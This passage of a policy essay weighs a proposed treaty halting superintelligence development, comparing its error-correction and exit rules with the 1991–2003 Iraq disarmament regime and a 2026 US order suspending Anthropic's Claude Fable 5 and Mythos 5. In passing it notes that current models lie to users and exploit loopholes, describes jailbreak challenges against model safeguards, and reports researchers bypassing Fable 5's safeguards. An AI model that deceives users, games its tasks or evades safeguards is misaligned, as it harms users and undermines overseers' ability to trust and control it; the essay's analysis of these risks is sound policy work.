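| Provision | Error it could correct | How one council member could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical body changes a limit or definition | Rule covers too much or too little | Veto |
| Director-General makes an emergency change | Rule is dangerously loose | Refuse to extend it after 30 days |
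| Technical body grants an exemption | Rule covers something harmless | Veto |
| Council amends the treaty | Rule or goal is wrong | Refuse consent |
| All members meet every three years | Any error that members notice | Refuse to act on what they find |

The Director-General has an emergency power to change limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, which could justify lowering a limit but would rarely justify raising one. For example, the Director-General could ban training at 10²³ FLOP the same day a new method made it dangerous, but the developer of a useful medical system delayed by the treaty would have to wait for an exemption.

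The council also appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, and the technical body proposes changes through that person. A member might be able to freeze the rules by refusing every candidate for the post, without vetoing any changes. The draft has no procedure for such a deadlock.

Specification errors would be easier to correct than under a rule that only banned large networks. Members promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means", and the technical body can extend the research restrictions to other kinds of AI. If the danger turned out to come from thousands of small programs working together, officials could act without rewriting the treaty's purpose. But if the purpose itself were wrong, for instance because superintelligence was much safer than the drafters believed, only an amendment could help. States outside the council could recommend one, but the council could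 ignore them. Amendments take effect once the council agrees, so more than a hundred governments could be bound by changes they had no vote on.

The treaty's rules for judgment errors are the most worrying. A challenge inspection requires the council's consensus, so China and the US could each block inspections on their own territory. The other country would still have its satellites and spies, and could use force on "credible evidence" without the council's approval. Blocking an inspection could therefore leave a suspicious government to choose between doing nothing and attacking an uninspected site.

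If the US bombed a climate laboratory it had mistaken for a forbidden AI project, the council would review the attack afterwards, but it would presumably need American consent to find the attack unjustified. A government can complain about misuse of force, and the accused must respond within five days, but the council settles the dispute. Smaller states would have some protection against each other, but very little against either of the council's founding members.

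Leaving the treaty wouldn't correct its errors either. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year, the coalition would remove the state's large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards, other members could still use force if the state tried to build superintelligence. A government that thought the ban was a mistake therefore couldn't leave and show the world a safe alternative.

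Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one departure might start a race. Finke recommends only four months' notice because, if a state outside the treaty began building a large data center, members would need to respond before it caught up, and a developer has already completed one such facility in about four months. Finke assumes that members couldn't reliably stop the outsider, whereas Scher and colleagues would have them do so, by force if necessary.

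Both plans would work differently if China or the US left. Under the MIRI draft, the remaining power would be the council's only member and could amend the treaty alone. The departing power would have to let its chief rival help disable its AI industry, and would probably refuse. Scher and colleagues mention stronger precautions, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. These would make withdrawal less attractive, but one mistaken order could destroy a country's AI services.

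### Could permitted research show that the ban should end?

The treaty has unlimited duration, and none of its fifteen articles sets conditions for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest some in their accompanying discussion. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over many years and an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a single global AI project that proceeded cautiously under international monitoring. Even then, lifting the ban would apparently take an amendment, which one council member could block.

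Under the treaty, researchers could train new models with up to 10²⁴ FLOP using approved techniques, and study existing models, some of which were trained with far more. Today's models sometimes lie to users, exploit loopholes in their tasks and give harmful answers to carefully designed requests. Scientists could spend decades learning to prevent this, and so build a long record of success.

Such a record might be weak evidence about superintelligence, however, if the hardest alignment problems appear only in much more capable systems. Suppose a promising method has a 50 percent chance of working on superintelligence. If it would pass each test on permitted models 99 percent of the time whether or not it would work on superintelligence, 20 successes would leave that chance at 50 percent. If a method that would fail later passed each test only 90 percent of the time, while one that would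 work still passed 99 percent of the time, 20 successes would raise the chance to about 87 percent. Researchers would need tests that reveal future failures, and it's hard to know whether a test does that without ever seeing a more capable system.

Even with today's models, passing a test can be misleading. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments had made the earlier result a condition for lifting a ban, they would have lifted it because the test was weak.

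The restrictions could also hinder alignment research. A new method for making models more honest might also make them more capable, and the technical body would have to decide whether the treaty allowed it. Developers couldn't use the method in monitored runs until it was on the approved list. An overcautious official could therefore delay the evidence that the restrictions were no longer necessary.

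The treaty has a possible remedy, because the technical body may authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, including training above the upper limit. Officials could use this power gradually by allowing one supervised project to train a slightly more capable model and test whether the safety methods still worked before deciding on the next step. For example, if they raised the project's limit tenfold every three years, it would reach 10²⁷ FLOP after nine years. Each step would provide evidence that research on existing models couldn't, but it would also carry some of the danger that the ban was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities before training it.

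This might also solve a problem with the order in which the conditions are met. The global project is one of the suggested conditions for ending the halt, but it may be the only place where researchers could gather evidence that the other conditions have been met. If governments waited for the alignment record before starting the project, they might wait forever. But starting it first would give its managers a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Finke thinks many states would dislike this, and adds that if the conditions required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in place by refusing to join.

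Some conditions are easier to verify but less informative about the danger. For instance, officials could count accidents and crimes involving AI. According to Finke, one database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A decline would be reassuring, but an absence of incidents with permitted AI doesn't show that stronger AI would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause incidents deliberately.

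A council of experts could consider all the evidence together. Finke warns that governments might weigh the dangers differently from the experts and resent losing the decision to them. If a government feared mass unemployment more than an AI takeover, it might want to keep the ban after the experts had declared alignment solved.

### Would the treaty encourage authoritarian rule?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the power to centralize chips, monitor training and track researchers, but argue that the current race is more dangerous for democracy. If a company built superintelligence and managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivaled economic, military or technological power. There would then be few ways to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. A halt would give countries time to build institutions that could share or limit that power.

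This is a strong reply to people who would otherwise let the race continue, particularly if they expect superintelligence soon, but a weaker one to people who prefer a short halt or domestic laws under the control of national courts. Governments would need the treaty's monitoring powers for as long as the ban lasted, and a later government could use them for its own purposes. An authoritarian government would also hold half the votes on the first Executive Council and help decide what research other countries' scientists could publish.

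MIRI notes that the US already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance, some of it on Americans. It suggests limiting any new powers to narrow purposes, making their use public and requiring several countries' consent. The American precedents are mixed. The US treated cryptographic techniques as military goods until 1996, which made it harder for private companies to develop and use them. In 1979, the government sued to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the government may classify private citizens' nuclear ideas as secret from the moment they think of them. Courts could correct some abuses of an AI research ban, but only if people were allowed to challenge it and judges were willing to rule on their cases.

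The treaty would still be much less intrusive than Bostrom's surveillance of everyone on Earth, because almost nobody owns 16 H100s. That advantage depends on the research ban. If dangerous training became possible on a home computer, governments would have to choose between monitoring homes and giving up on the AI ban, a choice MIRI hoped to avoid.

### How long should a halt last?

Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They accept that five years might reduce the danger substantially but doubt that it would be enough. Governments would also need time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They argue that leaders could shorten the halt if the work went faster than expected.

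That argument is convincing only if the halt is easy to end, and under the draft treaty both council members would have to agree to end it. Suppose the ban had done its job, and at each three-year review there was a 20 percent chance that both would vote to end it. Ending it would take five reviews on average, or about 15 years. If one country benefited from keeping the other out of advanced AI, it might never agree.

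Finke's fixed-term agreement would last five years. If members still couldn't agree on the conditions for loosening it, they could extend it for two years or end it. Finke suggests that if unanimity seemed too unlikely, agreement among some members could be enough to move to the next phase.

This would make a ban much easier to end, whether it was mistaken or necessary. If members could keep renewing every two years, a ban would need 13 renewals to last 31 years. Even with a 90 percent chance of success each time, it would have about a one-in-four chance of lasting that long. Someone who thinks alignment will take decades would therefore prefer the MIRI draft, while someone more afraid of a permanent ban would prefer Finke's plan.

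According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favored slower development, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. This milder policy would let developers keep building better systems and learning about alignment as they did. It also wouldn't stop anyone from building a better enforcer, so any mistake in the rules would probably do less lasting damage.

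Competition limits how much time such a slowdown could gain. Finke puts the leading American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues think a pause by the US alone might gain around six months. American companies could gain a year or two only if Chinese developers slowed down as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up.

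A two-year limit might not require the research ban. At the threefold rate, the 16-chip limit would fall only to 1.8 chips in two years, which few households own. At the faster rates in MIRI's later estimate, it would fall to the level of home computers within 13 to 19 months, so even a short slowdown might need some restrictions on research.

A fixed term can also end at the wrong time. New START, the last in a series of treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was days from expiring in 2021 when the two countries extended it for five years. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired. If an AI ban lapsed similarly, developers could resume with the chips and better algorithms that had accumulated in the meantime, even if no one had solved alignment.

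## The disarmament of Iraq, 1990 to 2003

Under the MIRI draft, either founding member could refuse to let the halt end. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each had the same power over its ban on certain Iraqi weapons. From 1991, the Council prohibited Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometers. It enforced the ban with inspections and trade sanctions, and some of its members also bombed Iraq. The first inspectors under the ban found a nuclear program that earlier inspectors had missed. In 2003, the US and Britain invaded Iraq to remove banned weapons that it no longer had.

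### A prohibition with no end date

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. Four days later, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 661, an embargo on almost all trade with Iraq. The embargo exempted food and medicine, but it also stopped the oil sales that normally paid for Iraq's imports, as *The Sanctions on Iraq* (Keeley, 2000) points out. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait early in 1991. The Council then kept the embargo in place to make Iraq disarm.

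Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on April 3, Iraq had 15 days to declare its prohibited weapons. It had to let international teams destroy them, along with related laboratories and factories, and promise never to acquire any more. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The Council also asked for plans to keep monitoring Iraq afterwards and set no date for the monitoring to end.

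The Council set different conditions for lifting the bans on exports and imports. Iraq could export oil again once the Council had approved a fund to compensate the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The Council promised only to review the import ban every 60 days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", a phrase that could cover almost anything. It also promised regular reviews of the arms embargo, but these excluded the prohibited weapons. If members disagreed at a review, the restrictions stayed in place.

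### The program that inspectors missed

Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited it twice a year. At the Tuwaitha research center, they checked two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building. According to the IAEA (1992), these occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, but the agency had no hard information.

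In 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a factory that used electromagnets to enrich uranium, as well as European centrifuge technology and plans for a bomb. Davis and Kay (1992), who had both served on the inspection teams, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the factory had put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from enough material for a bomb. They thought Iraq might have put $5 billion to $10 billion worth of equipment and labor into the program since 1981 and had employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

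Iraq also had a faster plan, which used uranium that the inspectors knew about. Soon after invading Kuwait, it started a crash program to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq intended to divert all of this fuel after a routine IAEA check in November 1990 and have the metal ready by April 1991. The coalition began bombing before then. The inspectors had counted the uranium accurately but could not tell from the count that Iraq was about to take it.

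The IAEA's mistaken confidence in Iraq was a judgment error that grew out of a scope error. The inspectors judged what they saw correctly, but they looked only at what Iraq had declared. Nobody within the inspection system corrected this. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, inspectors would probably have kept visiting only a quarter of the Tuwaitha nuclear site, and Iraq might have had enough material for a bomb by 1993.

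### Seven years of inspection

Iraq went on deceiving the new inspectors. On July 7, 1991, its foreign minister wrote to the UN describing a "peaceful nuclear programme", according to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry. Until October, Iraq described the Al Atheer site as a center for producing materials, then admitted that it also served the weapons program. After Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, fled the country in August 1995, Iraq released much new information about its centrifuges and the explosive part of the bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

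Some accusations were false. The inspectors heard that Iraq might have hidden an underground reactor for making plutonium in Salah al-Din province. The IAEA's tenth inspection team searched the site and the surrounding area. It found no underground facility, and the documents it collected didn't support the report. Because the inspectors could check the site themselves, the false report led to little more than an inspection.

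By 1998, UNSCOM had dismantled much of Iraq's arsenal but couldn't confirm Iraq's claim to have destroyed the rest itself, and Iraq was obstructing the inspectors. In December, the inspectors left, and the US and Britain bombed Iraq for four days to punish the obstruction. The inspectors didn't return for almost four years, so the bombing also left governments without the people who could have told them whether Iraq was rearming.

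A year later, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and offered to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until late 2002, when the US was preparing for war and the Council had passed Resolution 1441.

### Missing weapons and missing records

Inspections resumed on November 27, 2002. By the end of February, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, all without notice, according to a UN summary reprinted by Scoop (2003). UNMOVIC's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, had told the Council in January that Iraq was giving prompt access to nearly every site but needed to do more on substance (UN News, *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'*, 2003).

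On March 7, Blix spoke to the Council again and said in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003) that inspectors looking for mobile biological weapons laboratories had found food-testing vehicles and seed-processing equipment. They had also searched for underground weapons factories with ground-penetrating radar and found none. At the same meeting, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, said his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program.

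The inspectors found a violation. Iraq argued that its Al Samoud 2 missile stayed within the permitted range, but a panel of international experts calculated that it exceeded the limit. Iraq accepted the finding and began destroying the missiles, with 34 destroyed by March 7. This dispute was settled without a war because the limit was exact and independent experts could calculate whether the missile exceeded it.

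The argument over the older weapons was much harder to settle. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed them in 1991, although the Council had required international supervision, and it had few documents to prove it. It was digging up the remains of bombs at one disposal site, but even a perfect count would show only how many it had destroyed there, and inspectors would also need to know how many it had made. Inspectors could also question the people who had taken part, but only 10 of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked for private interviews had accepted on its terms.

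Blix thought that a country with such a highly developed administration should have more documents. Iraq had recently named many of the people who destroyed the weapons, so he reasoned that records of the quantities must exist as well. This was a sensible inference, especially after Iraq had lied for years. But Charles Duelfer, a former UNSCOM official who later led the American search for the weapons, found that Saddam's government had carefully avoided keeping written records (PBS, 2004). Iraq could have destroyed its weapons and still had few documents to prove it.

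Missing records are weaker evidence of hidden weapons if an innocent government would often fail to produce them too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an official thought it equally likely that Iraq had hidden weapons and that it had destroyed them all. Suppose also that a government hiding weapons would fail to produce records 90 percent of the time. If an innocent government would fail to produce them only 10 percent of the time, missing records would raise the official's estimate of the chance of hidden weapons from 50 to 90 percent. If an innocent but secretive government would fail to produce them 80 percent of the time, the estimate would rise only to 53 percent.

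The inspectors' failure to find anything should then have lowered the estimate. If they had a 70 percent chance of finding something by March, provided it was there, finding nothing would reduce the 90 percent estimate to 73 percent and the 53 percent estimate to 25 percent. But an official who believed that Iraq could hide anything from inspectors would have no reason to lower the estimate.

Because Iraq had earlier hidden a huge weapons program from the IAEA, officials had good reason to start out suspicious, to read gaps in the records as concealment, and to doubt that empty sites proved much. Together, these judgments left Iraq with almost no way to prove that it had disarmed, since it could not hand over weapons that no longer existed.

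Blix never claimed that the weapons existed. He told the Council that he needed "months" to resolve the main questions and that monitoring would continue afterwards. The threat of Iraqi weapons was nevertheless the main reason the US and Britain gave for going to war, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004). The two governments also argued that resolution 678, the Council's 1990 authorization of force to free Kuwait, had never lapsed and that Iraq's later violations had revived it. On March 19, in a speech published as *Disarming Iraq* (2003), Blix presented UNMOVIC's plan for the remaining work. The UN had withdrawn his inspectors the day before, and the war began on the day he spoke.

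### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The US sent its own investigators, the Iraq Survey Group, who worked from May 2003 to September 2004. Their first leader was David Kay, who had led three of the IAEA teams that uncovered the nuclear program in 1991. He resigned in January 2004, and Duelfer took over.

Duelfer concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 war and ended its nuclear program. *US 'Almost All Wrong' on Weapons* (Priest and Pincus, 2004) reports that he found Iraq's ability to make nuclear weapons had "progressively decayed" and saw no concerted effort to restart the work. Nobody outside Iraq could tell that the sanctions and inspections had achieved most of what the Council wanted.

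Duelfer also believed that Saddam wanted to rebuild the weapons once the sanctions had ended and the economy had recovered, as the Iraq Inquiry notes. If he was right, lifting every restriction in the late 1990s would have been dangerous. The evidence for this intention is weaker than the evidence that the stockpiles were gone. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of the Survey Group's report that deals with Saddam's plans, acknowledges that his government had no written strategy for reviving the weapons. His subordinates inferred his goal from long acquaintance and occasional remarks. The Council had also always intended monitoring to continue after the trade sanctions ended.

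### The reverse veto

A Security Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the US, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto it. A resolution with no end date stays in force until the Council decides otherwise, so one permanent member can also block any attempt to end it. The legal scholar David Caron called this the reverse veto.

In May 1999, Russia, France and China proposed lifting the oil embargo once weapons monitors were in place. In June, Britain changed its position, leaving the US as the only permanent member opposed to suspending or lifting the sanctions, according to an Associated Press report summarized by Global Policy Forum, a group that followed the UN's work. The sanctions lasted another four years.

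A veto also lets a country add conditions that the others never agreed to. In 1997, the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the US did not accept that sanctions should end if Iraq complied only on weapons. This gave Saddam less reason to cooperate, since disarming might not end the sanctions while he stayed in power. It also made his obstruction weaker evidence that he had weapons.

Iraqi civilians suffered most from the sanctions, though people still dispute how many died. In 1995, the Council allowed Iraq to sell limited amounts of oil to buy food and medicine. The harm to civilians eventually led the UN to change how it imposes sanctions, but too late to help Iraq. Every sanctions regime it has created since 2004 has targeted particular people, goods or activities instead of a whole economy, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023).

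With no legal way out of the sanctions, some governments and traders stopped complying with them. By 2000, the sanctions were gradually eroding, The Independent reported, citing Duelfer's findings. Erosion of this kind relieves a country whether or not it has disarmed.

The Council lifted most of the sanctions with resolution 1483 on May 22, 2003, more than twelve years after the war over Kuwait. The US, which had opposed lifting them the longest, proposed the resolution together with Britain. Nobody had yet verified that Iraq had disarmed, and the Survey Group was only starting work, but Saddam Hussein no longer governed Iraq.

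### Sunset clauses in practice

Partly in reaction to Iraq, the Council began setting time limits on its sanctions. For example, the sanctions it imposed on Liberia in 2001 were to end after a year unless the Council renewed them. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, compares such clauses with trigger terminations, which end a measure when a particular person or body reports that something has happened.

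A condition for ending a measure works only if it can still be met. In 1999, the Security Council decided that sanctions on the Taliban would end once the UN secretary-general reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. His death in 2011 made that impossible. The Council had changed those sanctions by then, but a condition for ending an AI ban could also become impossible to meet, for instance if it depended on a state that no longer existed.

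Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any state in the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This procedure would expire if nobody used it within ten years. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, less than two months before the deadline. Nine of the Council's fifteen members voted against continuing the relief, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). The sanctions returned in late September, though Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid.

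An end date can also weaken enforcement without ending the prohibition. The UN's sanctions on North Korea have no time limit, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed regular renewal. Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal in March 2024. RUSI's *Russian veto points to 'grim future' for North Korea sanctions enforcement* (2024) reports that Aaron Arnold, a former member of the panel, called the sanctions' future "grim".

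| Measure | What happens if the Council can't agree | Who gains from a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq sanctions (1991) | They continue | A permanent member that wants sanctions |
| Liberia sanctions (2001) | They end after a year | A permanent member that wants them gone |
| Iran sanctions under the 2015 deal | They return after a complaint | A permanent member that wants them back |
| North Korea monitoring panel | It closes, but the sanctions stay | A permanent member that wants less monitoring |

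Every design in the table keeps the veto but determines whom it helps, and the right choice depends on whether it would be worse to keep an unnecessary ban or to let a needed one lapse. Caron thought the Council could lawfully include an easier voting rule for ending a measure in the original resolution. Galbraith adds that members may refuse to pass a resolution they know will be hard to undo, while an easier exit might persuade a hesitant member to accept stronger terms. The drafters of an AI ban could face the same choice between a ban that is hard to end and one that more states would join.

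### Who corrected the errors

Inspectors corrected the first error in 1991, about ten years after the secret program began, and only because Iraq had lost a war and had to let them in. American investigators corrected the second in 2004, about 18 months after the invasion and 13 years after Iraq had destroyed the weapons. By then, the war had killed more than 1,000 Americans (*U.S. was ‘almost all wrong’ on Iraq threat, report says*, Lawrence Journal-World, 2004) and many thousands of Iraqis. The UN Security Council still kept its special weapons restrictions on Iraq until December 2010.

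Both corrections depended on outside powers sending armies into Iraq or forcing its government to admit inspectors. Under a worldwide AI ban, there would be no outside power to do the same.

Weapons are also easier to find than AI models. After 16 months with free access to the country, the Survey Group had good reason to believe that Iraq had no large stockpiles. A forbidden AI model can fit on a few hard drives, so an equally long search that found nothing would be much weaker evidence that nobody had one.

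People ran the Iraqi inspections, and some of them changed their minds. Duelfer said he had expected to find more weapons than he did. He could report finding fewer because his job was to find out what Iraq had. An AI enforcer that was certain the weapons existed might have gone on searching.

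## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Officials took years to learn that they had been wrong about Iraq, but in June 2026 the US government took 18 days to reverse an over-broad order against Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude. The order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

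### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations to use in defending computer systems.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national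 security threat without giving details.

The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The letter required Anthropic to get a license "until further notice" before transferring either model to any country or any "foreign person", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreign citizens in the US who weren't permanent residents, some of whom worked at Anthropic. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The administration said it was concerned that hostile actors could get around the safeguards, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

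Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26 and withdrew it on June 30.

| Date | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Selected organizations | The public |
| June 12, late evening | No customers | No customers |
| After June 26 | Over 100 approved US companies and agencies | No customers |
| After July 1 | Approved organizations, with more to follow | The public |

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for doing so and promised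 no notice, hearing or appeal.

### How the rule came to cover everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export license. The department can send one without publishing a rule or asking for comments, and had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes the June order as the first use of export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in public use.

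The letter cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

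The second power is meant to restrict a small number of foreign spies and their suppliers. Lutnick applied it to every foreign person in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Anthropic then had to cut off Americans too, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

This was a scope error. Officials wrote a broad rule that covered foreigners rather than only spies. The restriction then widened from foreigners to everyone because Anthropic lacked information about users' nationality. An internet address gives some idea of where a user is, but it doesn't show their citizenship. Many requests also came from software that other companies had built on the models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that the rule could reach people who used the models indirectly,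 through internal tools and automated agents. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees as well as its own customers.

A quick and fairly accurate nationality check wouldn't have been enough. If a model had 200 million users, half of them foreign, and the company could guess nationality correctly 99 percent of the time, the company would still serve a million foreigners illegally and turn away a million Americans.

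Penalties make a company even more cautious. Let f be the chance that a particular user is foreign, V the profit from serving an American, and P the expected penalty for serving a foreigner by mistake. The company does better to block the user when f × P > (1 − f) × V, or equivalently when f > V/(V + P). If the penalty were 1,000 times the profit, the company would block anyone with more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being foreign. Few users could prove their nationality that convincingly in an afternoon, so the company would switch off the model for nearly everybody.

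A treaty enforcer could cause the same problem. If it barred one country's citizens from renting large computer clusters and threatened severe penalties, cloud companies that couldn't identify their customers might stop renting clusters to anyone. The enforcer could avoid this by making the companies check every customer's passport, but then it would have to collect much more information about innocent people.

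### A list of permitted users

Lutnick's letter of June 26 exempted an attached list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had to prove that a user belonged to a listed organization, but no longer had to prove that anyone was American.

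Mythos 5 returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because it had few users and Anthropic already knew who they were. Fable 5 stayed offline for several more days. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", too many for anyone to list. To restore Fable 5 to the public, Lutnick had to drop the nationality rule entirely.

A ban on large clusters could work the way the Mythos list did, with inspectors listing the approved data centers, as long as the ban's computing limit stayed well above what home computers can reach.

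### Was the order justified?

The best argument for the order is that officials had to decide quickly, with a powerful model already in public use. If the safeguards had a serious gap, someone might exploit it before the investigation was finished, and taking the model offline later wouldn't undo an attack. A short suspension was largely reversible. DigitalToday reports that the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and concluded that the evidence was sufficient.

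Officials also said they had tried persuasion first. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

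Anthropic replied that the report showed nothing special about Fable 5. It tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that they could produce the same results. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government's response was far out of proportion. These are useful checks, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. An administration official answered that the other models on the market were less capable than Mythos and so didn't pose the same threat.

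The government's own evaluators do not appear to have settled the dispute. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that this work belonged to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic reports that researchers at the center tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap that worries officials.

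The criticism of how the government acted is more convincing. Kessler confirmed that the order hadn't gone through an interagency review, and said that such letters didn't need one. Anthropic complained that officials had shown it no written evidence. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) notes that Amodei had argued for this blocking power only days earlier, with protections against arbitrary decisions.

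Some critics suspected retaliation. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused some military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection. An enforcer that acts against one company by private letter will have trouble dispelling such suspicions, even when its motives are good.

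The legal basis was also doubtful. Rozenshtein considered it at least plausible on its face, but wasn't sure that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as something other than an export. The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code. According to the essay, the government would probably reply that a rival could ask enough questions to train a copy.

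The order may have harmed security too. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives wrote to Lutnick about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of advanced AI, and that the suspension shortened it. On the facts available, a brief suspension was defensible as a precaution, but an order with no end date that covered every foreigner was not the best way to impose it. A 30-day limit would not have constrained the government, which lifted the order after 18 days.

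### What made correction possible

Lutnick had signed the order, so everyone knew he could lift it, and when he changed his mind, he needed only to sign another letter. By contrast, one permanent member of the Security Council could keep the sanctions on Iraq in place against the wishes of the rest. But an official who can lift an order alone can restore it just as easily. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to ask Lutnick what criteria he would use and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

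Anthropic also had the resources to object effectively. It published its disagreement the same day and sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Tom Brown, one of its founders, later met Lutnick. US officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the negotiations seem to have mattered more than the lawsuit or the letters. Few companies could negotiate on equal terms with a cabinet secretary, but Anthropic was worth $965 billion. The government also had its own reason to settle, because a long suspension might have damaged confidence in the American AI industry.

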